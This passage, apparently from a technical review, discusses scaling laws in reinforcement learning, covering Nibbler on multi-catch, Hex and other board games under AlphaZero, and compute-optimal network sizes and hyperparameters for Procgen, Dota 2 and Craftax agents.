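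The number of steps grows linearly, but compute grows faster because a larger instance also needs a larger Nibbler, which takes more computation per step. From 8 to 128 boards, the number of steps grows about 16-fold and the number of input weights 21-fold, so reaching the threshold takes over 300 times as much computation, slightly more than the square of the increase in size. Beyond a few hundred boards, where the weights for choosing bits dominate, the growth in computation would approach the cube of the increase in size.

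In a second experiment, Modayil and Abbas tested whether Q-learning could succeed with better settings. They varied its learning rate, its momentum (how far each update carries over earlier ones) and the shape of its network, with up to 4,096 hidden units. Many combinations worked with 8 boards, but with 32 boards, the best average reward stayed below −0.05 through 40 million steps, while Nibbler's was above 0.04 by then. Judging from these rewards, Nibbler caught about two thirds of the hot balls and the best Q-learning agent at most 30%, compared with 20% for a paddle that moves at random.

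The third experiment varied the number of hidden units at several problem sizes while holding the learning rate fixed. As long as training remained stable, both Nibbler and Q-learning reached the threshold sooner with more hidden units. In the power law $T = a n^k$, which relates learning time $T$ to the number of boards $n$, a larger network lowered the coefficient $a$ but did not measurably change the exponent $k$, so the lines for different networks were parallel on logarithmic axes. Modayil and Abbas mention that sweeps over learning rates gave similar results. If this held generally, an experimenter could save compute by measuring the exponent with small networks, but only at problem sizes where those networks still learn.

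Nibbler also worked on boards that differed from one another, with 5 to 10 rows, a steady wind that blew some balls left or right, and widely varying waiting times. Learning time grew in much the same way at two learning rates. When the wind blew at random, Nibbler's predictions and behaviour became very noisy and it did substantially worse, a result Modayil and Abbas report in one sentence and don't plot. The way Nibbler chooses inputs may be part of the problem. In these experiments it replaced a chosen bit as soon as another had a even slightly larger weight, then had to learn the new bit's weights from scratch, so noisy estimates could make it keep swapping bits.

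### Is the comparison fair?

Nibbler's resources grew with the task, while those of the main baselines mostly didn't. At 128 boards, Nibbler had 65,536 hidden units and Q-learning still had 256. The baselines' decline in the main experiment therefore shows that a network of fixed width fails on a large enough instance, which is unsurprising. When Modayil and Abbas fixed the number of predictions Nibbler could make, its performance also collapsed, at 32 boards.

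The sweep over Q-learning settings is a better comparison, though still imperfect. With 32 boards and a single hidden layer of 4,096 units, Q-learning has about 7.3 million input weights, five times as many as Nibbler, but only a quarter of Nibbler's hidden units. The closest match is a reduced Nibbler on 16 boards with 32 hidden units per prediction (1,024 in total). It earned more reward than a Q-learning agent with 1,024 hidden units and ran faster, with roughly an eighth of the input weights. This is good evidence that grouping the inputs helps on this task, independently of network size. The sweep stopped at 40 million steps, so it doesn't rule out that a fully connected network could learn 32 boards with longer training.

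The learning rates also differ. Nibbler's is $0.001/\sqrt{n}$, which falls from about 0.00035 at 8 boards to 0.00009 at 128, while Q-learning and QV-learning used 0.001 at every size in the main experiment. Nibbler's learning-rate exponent of −0.5 is therefore a design choice, not a measured result. The difference in learning rate is unlikely to explain Q-learning's failure at 32 boards, because the Q-learning sweep tried other rates at that size.

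The evidence for the slope itself is thin. The main curves average three runs each for Nibbler and QV-learning, ten for Q-learning and two for Rainbow, and the sweep used two runs per setting. That is enough to tell an agent that learns from one that doesn't, but two or three runs can't reliably separate a doubling ratio of 2.0 from one of 2.2. Modayil and Abbas say that more runs would strengthen the comparison.

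The design of multi-catch also explains part of the slope. A ball is hot with probability $2/n$, so each board is hot half as often when the number of boards doubles. An agent that learns about each board separately needs some number of rewarded balls on most of them, and the time to see that many grows in proportion to $n$. The lowest doubling ratio such an agent can achieve on large instances is therefore about 2. Nibbler came close to this limit, so finding the groups among thousands of shuffled bits added little to the growth. An agent that recognised all the boards as copies of the same game might do better by applying what it learned on one board to the others.

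Other kinds of difficulty hardly grow with the number of boards. The horizon is constant because a ball takes 10 steps to fall and the reward follows a few steps later, whether there are 2 boards or 128. There are always three actions. A random paddle catches one hot ball in five, so an untrained agent receives a positive reward every 40 to 50 steps at any size, whereas in Deep Sea random actions find the reward exponentially less often as the grid grows. The linear law therefore covers tasks that gain more independent parts to observe. It gives no reason to expect linear growth when a task requires longer plans or harder exploration.

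The larger limitation is that it is unclear how general the approach is. Modayil and Abbas write that they "constructed the measures, the algorithms, and the domain" to capture the phenomenon they wanted to study. Nibbler's settings also match the domain. It makes two predictions per board, and each board has exactly two bits that signal a reward. It selects 82 inputs for each prediction, more than the 56 on a board. Selecting 30 or fewer made it much worse, while selecting 70 or more only slowed it slightly, so a user needs a rough idea of the size of the groups. Someone with recordings from neurons would have to guess how many predictions to make per group and how many inputs to select for each.

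Nibbler can learn multi-catch efficiently because simple linear statistics reveal the groups. Modayil and Abbas don't expect efficient learning on problems without such regularity.

### Follow-ups and later testbeds

Nibbler's way of choosing inputs came from *Adapting the Function Approximation Architecture in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Martin and Modayil, 2021), which dealt only with prediction. In that paper, a simulated frog had 4,000 on-off light sensors scattered at random across its field of view and had to predict when it would catch an insect. It was not given the sensors' positions, and noise replaced half of the readings with random values. The earlier algorithm chose at random which signals to predict, whereas Nibbler uses the reward to guide this choice.

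Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025), in *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the earlier selection method on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders, which were not designed for it. They used a DQN agent with one hidden layer. They ran the selection method for 5 million steps, then fixed the connections it had chosen, about 9% of those in a fully connected network, and trained a new agent with them. Each result was averaged over 30 runs, far more than in the multi-catch experiments.

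Connecting inputs that help to predict one another worked better than connecting inputs at random in Breakout, but worse in Space Invaders. In Breakout, the agent with selected connections scored about 10, statistically indistinguishable from the fully connected network's 11 and better than an agent with the same number of random connections. In Space Invaders, the fully connected network scored about 50, random connections about 40, and selected connections less than either. A different method, which trained a full network with a penalty on large weights and then removed the smallest weights, matched the fully connected network in both games. Davelouis and colleagues point out that this method chooses connections for the same objective that the agent later learns, while the prediction method optimises something else.

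These results weaken the case that Nibbler would transfer to ordinary games, but they don't test how it scales. The connections were fixed while the new agent learned, the reward didn't guide the choice of predictions, and each game had only one size, with 400 or 600 inputs. Multi-catch has about that many inputs with 7 to 11 boards, and the fully connected agents also did well on multi-catch with up to 8 boards.

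Most later work on scaling in reinforcement learning also keeps the size of the task fixed. Zheng and colleagues, for example, fitted their laws in two unchanging games and argue that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary environments. A few newer testbeds have an adjustable dimension, and they make tasks larger in ways that multi-catch doesn't.

One of them is CoNE, a navigation task in which the number of actions grows along with the number of states. With $D$ dimensions and $M$ positions along each, it has $M^D$ states and $2^{2D}$ joint actions, or almost 17 million actions at $D = 12$. Each joint action combines many small choices, and the best combination in one place may drop the agent into a pit in another. *SAINT* (2025) reports that agents that make the small choices independently or one after another get worse or stop improving as the number of choices grows. Its own policy network,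 which considers the choices together, earned the most reward at every size tested. As with Nibbler, the algorithm that held up best had a network suited to how the parts of the task interact.

*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) introduces tasks in which the experimenter can set the number of state variables and the number of action variables separately. A fixed random network computes the best action from all the state variables at once, so the task, unlike multi-catch, doesn't divide into independent groups. The agent's reward depends on how close its action comes to the best one, so the experimenter can measure exactly how far any agent falls short.

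Pleiss and colleagues trained three standard actor-critic agents (PPO, SAC and TD3), with ten runs per setting. TD3 did very well on simple tasks but deteriorated fastest as the number of variables increased, and SAC was the most robust. The researchers mainly wanted to show that the testbed works, and they did not fit a scaling law. They used standard settings throughout, so the agents, like the main multi-catch baselines, were not tuned to the size of the task.

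Adding action variables to this testbed makes rewards rarer, which complicates any scaling law fitted on it. Each variable runs from 0 to 1, and the agent earns a reward only if its average error across the variables is below 0.25. Uniformly random actions meet that condition about a quarter of the time with 4 action variables, 7 or 8% of the time with 16, and about 0.2% of the time with 64. An agent that stays near the middle of the range does better. Still, a curve of learning time against the number of action variables would combine the effect of a larger network output with the effect of harder exploration. Multi-catch separates these effects by keeping the reward rate constant.

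## Board games of different sizes

The boards in multi-catch hardly interact, and Nibbler's learning time grew roughly in proportion to their number. In an ordinary board game, any piece can affect any other, so larger boards make the game harder. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much harder, and was the first study to scale the problem as well as the model.

The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size. A 3×3 board allows at most $3^9$ (about 20,000) arrangements of tokens and empty cells, while a 9×9 board allows up to $3^{81}$ (about $4 \times 10^{38}$).

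### AlphaZero and Elo

Jones trained the agents with AlphaZero, a self-play method in which a network guides a tree search. The search examined 64 positions before each move, going deeper into the moves that had done best so far.

If player A's Elo rating is $\Delta$ points above player B's, A's expected score is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. Behind the formula is a simple model in which each player has a strength $\gamma$, A beats B with probability $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A + \gamma_B)$, and the rating is $400\log_{10}\gamma$. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, drew the consequence for scaling laws. If Elo rises by $s$ points for every tenfold increase in compute, strength is a power law in compute with exponent $s/400$.

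### The law for Hex

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards with sides of 3 to 9, using about 500 GPU-hours. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other, with 1,024 games per pair. He set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to zero, and the best agents roughly matched it.

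The highest rating at each amount of compute forms the compute-efficient frontier. On every board it starts flat at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. One formula describes the climb on all seven boards:

$$\text{Elo} = 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

$C$ is training compute in FLOPs and $b$ is the side of the board. The Elo floor is $570 - 270b$ and the ceiling is 0. Tenfold more compute adds about 500 Elo on any board, and each added row lowers Elo by 430 if compute is fixed.

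Setting the rating to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play. This compute grows sevenfold with each added row, or about 118,000-fold from the 3×3 board to the 9×9 board. The growth is exponential, but the number of possible arrangements grows far faster, by a factor of about $10^{34}$ over the same range. Reaching near-perfect play on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

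Two other figures in Jones's text are probably wrong. Jones writes that each added row multiplies the compute needed for any improvement over random play by 4, and widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 Elo. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, repeats the first figure. The fitted parameters in the latest version of Jones's paper give a factor of 2 and 270 Elo instead. The figures in the text are also inconsistent with one another. If each row multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7 and the compute needed for the first improvement by 4, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 7/4, which corresponds to only about 120 Elo. A gap that widened by 500 Elo per row would grow by 3,000 Elo between the smallest and largest boards, but Jones's plots cover a range of only about 2,000.

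With the fitted parameters, the sevenfold increase is the product of two factors. Each added row doubles the compute needed to start improving. It also multiplies the ratio between the compute needed for perfect play and the compute needed to start improving by 3.4, because there is more to learn between random and perfect play. An agent that has to stay a fixed number of points above random play therefore needs only twice the compute for each added row, while one that has to play perfectly needs 7 times as much.

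The range of board sizes is wide enough to distinguish this exponential from a simple power law. A power law that matched the exponential at side lengths 3 and 9 would have an exponent of 10.6, and at side length 6 it would require 4.6 times as much compute as the exponential. That difference corresponds to about 340 Elo, a third of the gap between random and perfect play on that board.

### Predicting larger boards from smaller ones

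Jones also fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict the frontiers of the larger ones. The error started small and fell roughly exponentially as Jones added boards to the fit. The residual variance, which is the variation that the predictions miss, is plotted on a scale from 0.3 down to 0.003. Jones therefore did validate the predictions, although Zheng and colleagues include the study among earlier ones that did not. The test was still less strict than a forecast made before training on the large boards, because Jones tried several formulas before settling on this one.

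The exact coefficients may be inaccurate, because Jones later found a bug in how the code computes a constant used in the tree search and warned that it probably affected the results. Most training settings, including the learning rate, were also the same on every board, so the factor of 7 applies to those settings and may not be the lowest possible.

Perfect play is hard to check directly on larger boards because no perfect opponent is available. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) reports that a winning strategy for Hex is known only up to 10×10, whereas common boards have sides of 11, 13 and 19. Jones's formula, extended to 19×19, gives about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs for perfect play, roughly seven times the training compute of Chinchilla. This extrapolates ten rows beyond the largest board in the experiment, so a modest error in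 the factor per row would compound ten times.

### What extra compute buys

Jones summarised the slope by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The same odds arise in a lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggested that a Hex agent might similarly have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, but called the match a coincidence on the evidence available.

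The match is only approximate, because the lottery gains exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute and Jones's fitted slope is 510. At Jones's slope, a player with twice the compute gains 154 Elo and wins 71% of games, and one with ten times the compute wins 95%, compared with 91% in the lottery. Neumann and Gros make the same point with exponents, about 1.3 for the fitted slope and 1 for the two-thirds rule. This suggests that training does somewhat better than drawing strategies at random. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the lottery's slope as a reference line for judging how efficiently language-model agents use compute.

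An agent can also spend compute while playing, by searching more positions before each move. For the 9×9 board, Jones fitted

$$\log_{10} T = -1.2\,\log_{10} C + 0.004\,\text{Elo} + 29$$

where $T$ is the compute spent at test time. To play at −500 Elo, an agent trained with $10^{15}$ FLOPs needs a test-time budget of $10^9$, and one trained with $10^{16}$ needs about $6 \times 10^7$. Ten times more training thus replaces about 15 times more search, until the search has shrunk to a single position.

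The rate at which training compute replaces test-time compute surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training. In absolute terms it does. In this example, $9 \times 10^{15}$ additional FLOPs of training save less than $10^9$ FLOPs of search. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise. Training happens once and search happens every time the agent plays, so the better use of compute depends on how much the agent will play.

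### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros asked whether other games follow similar laws. They kept each board at one size and varied the network and the training compute. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles on a 6×6 board, rotating one quarter of the board after placing each marble. Players have at most 7 choices per turn in Connect Four and 288 in Pentago.

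The networks had hidden layers 4 to 256 neurons wide, and the researchers trained six copies for each setting. With ample training, playing strength grew as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. On the compute-efficient frontier, it grew as compute raised to the power 0.55 in both games. Elo ratings followed these trends until the agents neared perfect play.

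The two exponents also predict the best network size for a given budget. Along the frontier, strength is proportional to $C^{0.55}$. If it is also proportional to $N^{0.88}$ for the networks on the frontier, then

$$N_{opt} \propto C^{0.55/0.88} \approx C^{0.62}$$

This step assumes that frontier networks, which stop training well before they converge, all reach about the same fraction of their final strength. The actual sizes of these networks fitted the predicted slope well. The exponent lies between two estimates for language models, 0.49 (Hoffmann and colleagues) and 0.73 (Kaplan and colleagues).

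The table compares the games. The results for Oware, a game in which players sow and capture seeds, come from an appendix to the same paper. The Oware exponents are less reliable because training had not converged.

| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Win rate with twice the compute | Strength exponent, compute | Strength exponent, parameters | Exponent of best network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
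| Hex | 510 | 71% | 1.3 | not fitted | not fitted |
| Connect Four | 220 | 59% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Pentago | 220 | 59% | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Oware | 148 | 56% | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Neumann and Gros could not explain why Hex has a much steeper slope, though they mention that the games differ and that Jones varied the depth of the networks as well as their width. Their law implies that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to a hundred times too small for their training budgets. But those programs played much larger games with convolutional networks, and a smaller network allows more search in a timed game.

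The close agreement between Connect Four and Pentago looks less impressive given an earlier experiment by the same two researchers. *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported parameter exponents of 0.35 for Connect Four and 0.65 for Pentago, using networks with two hidden layers trained for 2,000 steps. The researchers then believed this was long enough for the largest networks to converge. The later experiment used 10,000 steps, a slightly different network and, for Connect Four, a longer phase of randomised moves at the start of each game. The exponents rose to nearly 0.9, and the difference between the games disappeared.

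The straight line was more robust than its slope. It appeared in both experiments, and also when Neumann and Gros rated the Connect Four agents only by their games against weakened and perfect versions of a solver. Under a rating method that doesn't assume Elo's formula, the line remained but flattened slightly for larger networks. Neumann and Gros consider the existence of a power law their main finding and expect better-tuned settings to change the exponents.

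### Why board games give clean laws

Part of the regularity comes from measuring performance in Elo. An agent 1,200 points below a perfect player wins about one game in a thousand against it, and an agent 800 points below wins about one in a hundred. The two agents would have nearly the same average return against the perfect player, although the stronger one would beat the weaker one 91% of the time. Elo reflects this difference because agents of similar strength play each other. Zheng and colleagues later adapted Elo to single-agent games.

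The scale used to measure performance also affects whether a lead in compute seems to last. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer whose compute grows exponentially eventually catches up with one whose compute grows faster. They class game performance as a measure on which the gap persists. In Hex, an agent with ten times the compute of another keeps a lead of about 500 Elo while both are improving, but the lead vanishes once both play perfectly.

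Self-play also makes learning easier than in many other reinforcement-learning tasks. The agent always faces an opponent of about its own strength, so it wins some games and loses others, and can learn from each result. The tree search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network trains to match them. The network also learns to predict the winner from actual results, whereas in TD learning it learns partly from its own predictions. Even with these advantages, the compute needed for Hex grows exponentially with board size, although Hex lacks the exploration problem that causes exponential growth in Deep Sea.

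The language-modelling practice of judging models by their prediction error doesn't transfer easily to board games. Neumann and Gros tested Connect Four networks of different sizes on positions from random games, using a perfect solver for the correct answers. Larger networks played better, but the error in predicting the winner changed little, falling and then rising as network size increased.

### Common positions and larger networks that play worse

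How often positions occur may explain the power laws. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that the frequency of positions follows Zipf's law, meaning that the $n$th most common position appears in proportion to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar rule. In games, the pattern arises from branching. Every Connect Four game starts from the empty board, the first move divides the games among seven positions, and each later position is rarer still.

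One theory is that language models learn separate skills in order of frequency, so larger networks have room for rarer skills and their loss falls as a power law with size. AlphaZero partly fits this theory. In Connect Four, the networks were most accurate on the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and take a conventional solver the longest to solve. Larger networks also predicted the winner better on positions from training games, unlike in the earlier test on random games.

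To test the connection, Neumann and Gros varied the amount of randomness in trained agents' choice of moves. This changed both the Zipf exponent and the exponent relating strength to network size, within a range where the agents were still equally likely to pick the best move in a given position. The result is good evidence that the mix of positions affects the scaling law, but it doesn't confirm the theory's formula, in which the scaling exponent is the Zipf exponent minus 1. For the positions in training games, that formula would give zero or less. The measured relation between the two exponents was also curved, whereas the theory predicts a straight line. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that no complete model yet connects position frequencies to Elo.

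The law fails in Oware and Checkers, where strength rises with network size up to a point, after which larger networks play worse. Neumann and Gros link the decline to captures. As pieces leave the board, many different games end in the same few positions, so some late positions become as common as openings. In Oware, late positions make up over 80% of positions outside roughly the hundred most common. The decline is not due to agents reaching perfect play, because Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

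The largest Oware networks predicted these endings better than smaller networks did, but they predicted openings worse. The gain on endings doesn't make up for the loss on openings, since a short search can solve most endings without the network. During training, the largest network's error on openings first fell and then rose, while its error on endings kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that the value of an opening changes as both sides improve, whereas the winner of a nearly finished game stays the same, so the network retains what it learned about endings but loses what it learned about openings.

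The mechanism is still a hypothesis. Removing all the late positions from training did not fix the failure in Oware, and the pattern is harder to see in Checkers. In their 2022 paper, the researchers suspected the input format, because the network's input in Oware is seed counts instead of on-off bits. They had seen the same failure in a toy game with non-binary inputs, where large networks trained well once a new network had to beat the current one before replacing it.

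## Scaling laws for actor-critic agents in video games

Two Hex agents can play each other to show which is better, and their ratings rise steadily with compute. Most video games have a single player and a score, which can stall for a long stretch of training and then jump. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) presented a way to fit scaling laws to such games without a smooth score. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues adapted Elo ratings to single-player games and tested their scaling laws on training runs with up to 100 times as much compute as the runs used to fit them.

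### Compute as the measure of performance

In Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooter from the Procgen collection, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It has to learn to aim and dodge before its average return reaches 5 or 10, but then needs only a little more skill to reach 15 or 20. The return therefore rises unevenly with compute, partly because of how the designers assigned the points.

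Hilton and colleagues replaced return with intrinsic performance, which is the minimum training compute needed to reach the same average return, across networks of all sizes in a given family. Suppose a small network reaches a return of 12 after $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, a medium one after $10^{16}$ and a large one after $2 \times 10^{16}$. Every agent with a return of 12 then has an intrinsic performance of $10^{16}$, including the small network that used three times as much compute. Doubling all the rewards in the game would change the returns but not the intrinsic performance.

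The researchers fitted this measure, $I$, with the formula

$$I = \left[\left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N} + \left(\frac{E}{E_c}\right)^{-\alpha_E}\right]^{-1/\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ counts the agent's interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are positive constants. As in the language-model laws, one term in the brackets is the penalty for a finite network and the other is the penalty for finite training. Training compute $C$ is proportional to $NE$, so the best network size follows from the same steps as for Chinchilla. Substituting $E = C/N$ and minimising the sum in the brackets over $N$ gives

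$$N_{opt} \propto C^{\alpha_E/(\alpha_N+\alpha_E)}$$

For Starpilot's hard mode, $\alpha_N = 0.453$ and $\alpha_E = 0.533$, so the exponent is 0.54.

By construction, the best agent at each compute budget has an intrinsic performance equal to that budget, so the compute-efficient frontier is a straight line with a slope of 1 in every game. This requirement also fixes $\beta$, through $1/\beta = 1/\alpha_N + 1/\alpha_E$, and the product $N_cE_c$, which leaves three free constants. The empirical part of the law is that the learning curves of small and large networks all follow one formula with these three constants, once the earliest part of training is excluded.

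The definition also limits what the law can predict. Hilton and colleagues used their trained agents to estimate the function that converts return to intrinsic performance, assuming only that it was increasing. They could therefore estimate it only up to the highest return those agents reached. As a result, the law can help researchers divide a larger compute budget between network size and experience, but it cannot predict the return they would get.

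Some games have a performance measure that scales smoothly without this conversion. Hilton and colleagues call such a measure a natural performance metric. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the agent either collects a coin or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes falls as a power law in intrinsic performance, with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.5. In the battle game Dota 2, a rating based on wins and losses works as such a metric until the agents become very strong.

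### Similar exponents, very different coefficients

Hilton and colleagues trained variants of PPO on three kinds of task. The first was a set of three Procgen games in easy and hard modes, with 200 million interactions per run. The second was a one-against-one version of Dota 2, with 14 to 83 billion interactions per run. The third was a reinforcement-learning version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which the agent sees a digit, chooses a label and earns a reward of 1 if the label is right.

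The exponent for the best network size was between 0.40 and 0.65 on Procgen when the researchers varied the width of the networks, about 0.76 on Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 on MNIST. The two language-model estimates, 0.49 and 0.73, both lie within this range. The coefficients differed far more. The table uses the fitted equations to work out when a network of a million parameters becomes the best choice:

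| Task | Exponent of best network size | Training compute (FLOPs) | Interactions or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.50 | $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 20 million |
| MNIST, shortest horizon | 0.80 | $4.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 20 million |
| Starpilot, easy | 0.65 | $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ | 71 million |
| Starpilot, hard | 0.54 | $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 220 million |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | 140 billion |

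Hilton and colleagues estimate that Dota 2 takes about 2,000 times as much training as MNIST for a network of the same size, which matches the compute column. Starpilot's compute is high partly because its convolutional network applies each parameter at many places in the image. It performs about 2,100 operations per parameter for each interaction, compared with 8 for the Dota 2 network.

The exact exponents are uncertain. In Starpilot's easy mode, the exponent was 0.65 when the researchers widened the networks and 0.51 when they deepened them. In CoinRun's easy mode, it was 0.46 using intrinsic performance and 0.53 using the failure ratio. The researchers also measured small budgets partway through long runs instead of giving each budget its own run and learning-rate schedule, a shortcut that can distort exponents. They warn against conclusions that depend on the precise values and do not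 rule out that careful measurement would give about 0.5 everywhere. However, such errors are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference in coefficients.

The fitted law also implies that larger networks save only a limited amount of experience. In Starpilot's hard mode, an infinitely wide network would match the final performance of the largest trained network with about half as many interactions. It would still need 18 million interactions to reach a return of around 20, roughly 10,000 times as many as a human player needs. Hilton and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair because people already know how to recognise objects.

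Running the game also uses compute. If one step of the game takes as much compute as one step of a network with $N_e$ parameters, the total compute is proportional to $(N + N_e)E$. A network much smaller than $N_e$ is usually a poor choice, since it saves little compute per step and needs more steps.

### Training time and the horizon

Hilton and colleagues suspected that the coefficients differ because some tasks have longer horizons, and used MNIST to test the effect of the horizon in isolation. Each digit is independent of the previous ones, so a label affects only the immediate reward. They still made the algorithm credit each label with all later rewards, discounted by $\gamma = 1 - 2/(h+1)$, where $h$ is the horizon. At $h = 1$ the discount factor is zero, so each label gets credit only for its own reward, while at $h = 256$ rewards from hundreds of unrelated digits add noise.

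The noise affects the gradient, the estimate of how to change the network's parameters. Its variance is approximately

$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the part inherent in the task and $\Pi$ sets the size of the part due to misplaced credit. Neither depends on $h$. A batch twice as large halves the variance, so an algorithm can offset extra noise with proportionally more samples. The number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore be a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon.

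Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions needed to label 99% of digits correctly at horizons from 1 to 256, and the counts closely followed such a line. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as the horizon grew, which the researchers attribute to poorly suited training settings.

The agent never has to explore in this task, because even random labels are right about one time in ten and every correct label earns an immediate reward. The linear law describes how hard it is to work out which action earned a reward the agent already receives. It doesn't apply to Deep Sea, where the hard part is finding the reward.

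The measured effect of the horizon is also small compared with the gap between tasks. In the fitted equations, raising the horizon from 1 to 128 multiplies the compute at which a million-parameter network is best by about 2.6. If that growth continued linearly, a 2,000-fold gap would require a horizon of more than 100,000 steps. The explicit horizon may contribute to the difference between MNIST and Dota 2, but these figures don't suggest that it explains most of it. This matters for forecasts that multiply training compute by a task's horizon.

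### Choosing the learning rate and batch size

Hilton and colleagues mostly tuned the learning rate at one network size and adjusted it for other sizes using a rule of thumb. Zheng and colleagues first fitted laws for the training settings, then used those laws in every later experiment. They trained A2C agents on Starpilot and on Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game with elements of Minecraft and the dungeon game NetHack.

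Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed the game *Craftax* to require exploration, memory and long-term planning. It generates nine new floors for each episode and has 65 achievements, from collecting materials to defeating a final boss. When each achievement earned one point, agents learned to avoid the dungeons, where they usually died quickly, so the designers made harder achievements worth 3, 5 or 8 points.

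For each of seven budgets from $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOPs, Zheng and colleagues tried every combination of seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four network sizes. With only a few runs per combination, the apparent best may simply have been lucky. They therefore resampled the runs 1,000 times, recorded the winning settings each time, and fitted power laws to all the winners. The final fits were:

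| Setting | Starpilot | Craftax | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | $7.14 \times 10^{-4}\,C^{0.39}$ | $0.28\,C^{0.26}$ | 2.5 and 1.8 times larger |
| Learning rate | $4.08 \times 10^{-3}\,C^{-0.023}$ | $1.57 \times 10^{-2}\,C^{-0.082}$ | 5% and 17% lower |

To test the method, they fitted the laws on budgets up to $10^{16}$ FLOPs and predicted the best settings at $10^{17}$. The predicted settings gave an average return of 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in the grid. In Craftax the figures were 63.5 and 64.8. In both games, the predicted settings came within about 2% of the best return in the grid.

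The paper's text describes the exponent for Craftax's learning rate as small and positive, but its table of fitted values gives −0.082. The learning rates in the later experiments agree with the table, falling from about 0.00087 at $10^{15}$ FLOPs to 0.00049 at $10^{19}$. The text may describe the first fit, on budgets up to $10^{16}$, while the table describes the final fit, which also includes larger budgets. An exponent so close to zero could easily change sign when those budgets are added.

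Zheng and colleagues remark that a nearly constant learning rate contradicts the usual advice to lower it as compute grows, but accounting for batch size removes much of the contradiction. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, and a common rule for the optimiser they used allows the learning rate to rise with the square root of the batch size. Dividing the fitted learning rate by this square root gives an adjusted rate that does fall as compute grows, and at almost the same pace in both games: as $C^{-0.22}$ in Starpilot and $C^{-0.21}$ in Craftax.

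*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) gives different advice for PPO. When more copies of the game run in parallel, it recommends making more updates while keeping the learning rate and the batch size of each update fixed. Larger batches with a higher learning rate use hardware better, but they sometimes made training unstable. This advice doesn't refute the A2C laws, because it concerns stability and PPO can reuse its data, but it is a reason to test those laws before applying them to other actor-critic methods.

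### The best network size

With the settings fixed by these laws, Zheng and colleagues repeated Chinchilla's isoFLOP procedure. They measured network size as the number of FLOPs spent on each frame, $M$, so that total compute is $C = MD$ for $D$ frames. At every budget they trained networks of several widths and took the top of a parabola through the results. Fitted on budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOPs, the laws were

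$$M_{opt} = 5.3\,C^{0.44} \ \text{(Starpilot)}, \qquad M_{opt} = 0.53\,C^{0.43} \ \text{(Craftax)}$$

The number of frames therefore grows as $C^{0.56}$ and $C^{0.57}$, slightly faster than the network.

At $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the Starpilot law overestimated the best size by 31% and the Craftax law by 3%. Agents of the predicted size scored only 8 Elo lower than agents of the best size in Starpilot and 25 lower in Craftax. The larger loss in Craftax, despite the more accurate prediction, is probably due to random variation between runs, since a 3% change in size should hardly matter. As in language models, performance changes little near the best size.

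The coefficients differ here as well. At $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the best Craftax network used about one fourteenth as much compute per frame as the best Starpilot network, so it trained on 14 times as many frames. The games' inputs may explain much of this difference, because the Starpilot agent has to interpret images, while the Craftax agent receives a coded description of the map and its own inventory.

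### Elo for games with one player

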